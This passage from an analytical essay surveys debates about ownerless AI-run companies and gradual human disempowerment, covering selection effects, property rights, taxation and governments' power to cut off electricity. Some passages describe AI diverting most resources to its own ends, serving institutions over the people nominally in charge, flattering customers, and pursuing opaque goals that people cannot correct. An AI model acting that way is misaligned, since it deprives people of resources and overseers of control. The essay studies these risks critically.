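Christiano replied that this would happen very slowly. He estimated that if the average saver put aside 99 per cent of their income and he put aside 95 per cent, his share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. At a steady 10 per cent return, the loss would be even smaller, about 30 per cent over nearly a century. Taxes typically transfer much more than that from people who save a lot to people who save little. This is a strong reply for people who own capital, but it is less reassuring for people who live on wages, since they could lose their income long before selection had any effect on wealth.

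Critch then suggested a faster mechanism. Suppose two cultures are competing for influence, and a group in one of them cares only about efficient production. The group makes its culture richer, so the other culture forms a similar group. The two groups share the same simple aim, so they cooperate better than the two cultures do and eventually take over both.

Christiano asked for a concrete example of that cooperation. He pointed out that American manufacturers that freely shared their methods with Chinese ones would do worse than American rivals that charged for theirs, so selection should work against such sharing. Critch replied that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But companies that only seek profits for their shareholders would make the same deal, so the example does not explain why production maximisers would have an advantage.

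Christiano and Critch still disagree, largely about how much it costs a company to keep serving people. Christiano thinks the cost is tiny, in which case owners can afford it indefinitely. Critch thinks companies that ignore human values gain a significant advantage early on, while AI is spreading, and that this could decide the outcome. Neither had data on the size of the advantage.

Christiano's question is less of a problem for a scenario with strictly ownerless companies, because the question assumes there are shareholders for the software to serve. Once the storage company's founder has left, its software could follow her instructions perfectly and still never pay anyone a profit. If she told it to grow, it could keep growing for no one's benefit without any failure of alignment. But people would have to create many such companies, or give them a great deal of money, before they mattered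 to the whole economy.

### Customers, property and governments

The economist Robert Murphy answered Alexander in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), arguing that the loop of steel and robots could not run out of control if people owned the raw materials. Suppose the people who own the ore and the power stations charge 6 tonnes of steel for each robot's supplies. The companies then keep only 9 of the 15 tonnes each robot produces and need 10 to replace it, so the loop shrinks. If the owners charged 4 tonnes, the loop could still grow, but the companies would be serving people, who would receive 4 tonnes of steel for every robot.

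Murphy added that if the robots could multiply using only materials they legally controlled, the problem would be badly defined property rights. But ordinary property rights would let an ownerless company buy a mine. Each mine owner might get a good price, but together the owners could sell the companies everything they needed to stop trading with people. Murphy's objection therefore holds only while people keep the mines.

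The argument also depends on governments protecting the companies without restraining them. That would be odd, because a court that can enforce the steel company's contracts can usually also enforce a tax on its profits, a limit on its pollution or an order to dissolve it. Critch's reason why they might is that each country would fear losing business to the others. Later in his story the companies' facilities are "well-defended", which suggests that the companies no longer need the courts. By then they would be holding their factories by force, and the danger would look more like an armed takeover than an economic problem.

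Carl Shulman, commenting on Critch's post, thought governments would act before then. He noted that the US economy exceeded $20 trillion and China's exceeded $14 trillion, and that powerful states regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown if AI advisers warned their leaders honestly. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that competition between two or more cultures would gradually remove human control and end in extinction this century. Shulman replied that AI that reliably served its users would eliminate most of this risk, though he accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks anyway.

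### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to culture and government. In its account, institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work. As AI takes over that work, including governing and producing what people read and watch, companies and governments have less reason to look after anyone. Losing influence in one area makes losses in the others harder to resist. For example, people without an income have less influence over a government, and a government that does not need them may let them become poorer still. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI that seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of human influence could be permanent and even lead to extinction.

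Davidson finds the economic part of this unconvincing. People would lose their wages but keep their investments, which AI could manage for them. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do, competition between copies may push their pay down to little more than the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest at more than 50 per cent. Arbel and colleagues also rely on taxation in their defence of the A-corp. Davidson does expect wealth to become extremely concentrated. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

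Davidson claims that income from capital goes to people, but ownerless companies are an exception. He briefly considers AI-only companies that can own property, make profits and lobby governments. He would want a human to ultimately own such a company unless there were strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned. His defence of human wealth thus depends partly on a legal requirement for human owners, which Bayern's work suggests some American states may not have.

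Kulveit replied to Davidson that property and taxation depend on the state, so people who live on investments or benefits need the state to keep treating them well. A person can also receive money in name without controlling it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the king's name, but the king has little say in how it is spent.

Davidson asked why the state would matter more than it does now, since property already depends on it. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf replied that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. This is a good answer, because people who lost their wages would lose that fallback even if their total income rose. The comparison with kings is less convincing. Another commenter pointed out that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so royal power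 did not fade quietly.

Kulveit also expects institutions to build AI that serves the institution rather than the people nominally in charge. Such AI could make a company ownerless in practice even if it still had registered shareholders. Davidson asked why the people in charge would not notice and change the AI's goals. One reply was that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then leave everything to their AI, and that others might have to do the same to keep up.

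Davidson tried to make the strongest case he could for Kulveit's side. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and customers who prefer flattering AI to truthful AI. In his scenario, people gradually come to accept AI keeping part of what it produces. Eventually anyone who wants to compete has to use AI that diverts more than 99 per cent of the resources to its own ends. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

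In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a critic from the social sciences, objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that speeds up the loss of human influence but not feedback that would slow it. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the union of American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects AI to spread differently in the European Union, China and the United States because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline in human influence less likely.

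This is a fair criticism of a story in which hardly anyone fights back, but it does not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and thinks people whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a political bloc to defend those companies.

### Whether such an economy would be stable

Legal persistence would depend most on people. A company is a legal person only while some state treats it as one, and a state could dissolve the steel company even if all its customers and suppliers were machines. Alexander speculated that highly intelligent companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth. Such a system might settle disputes between the robot maker and the steel company, but it would not oblige a human court to recognise either company.

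A government that taxed the companies heavily would have a reason to keep them in existence. But if it spent a quarter of their profits on schools and pensions, the companies would be supporting people, whatever the software's goals were. An economy that serves no people is therefore possible only if governments collect little from it or spend the revenue on more machines.

A small loop of companies would be fragile. If the robot maker failed, the steel company would lose its only supplier and its only customer at once. A network of a thousand companies with several suppliers each would be sturdier, unless they all ran on the same model and shared its mistakes. Such a network would also lack the steady demand of an ordinary economy, where people go on buying food and heating when companies stop investing. If the steel company expected slower growth and ordered fewer robots, the robot maker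 would need less steel, and both could shrink.

The network's goals might stay stable even if those of its member companies do not. A storage company that kept maintaining its founder's archive could lose ground to one that dropped the archive and expanded. Over time, most of the surviving companies might pursue growth, though few started with that aim. Critch supposes that their real objectives lie in opaque software that developers tuned for productive business in the early days. People would then find it hard to tell what the companies were pursuing, let alone correct it.

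Cutting off electricity would be the most direct way for people to control these companies, since neither the robots nor the software can work without it. If a government cut off one storage company today, some files would be lost. If a network of automated companies grew the country's food and pumped its water, cutting off the companies' power would endanger the people the government was trying to protect. A government would also lose this option if it let the companies buy the power stations.
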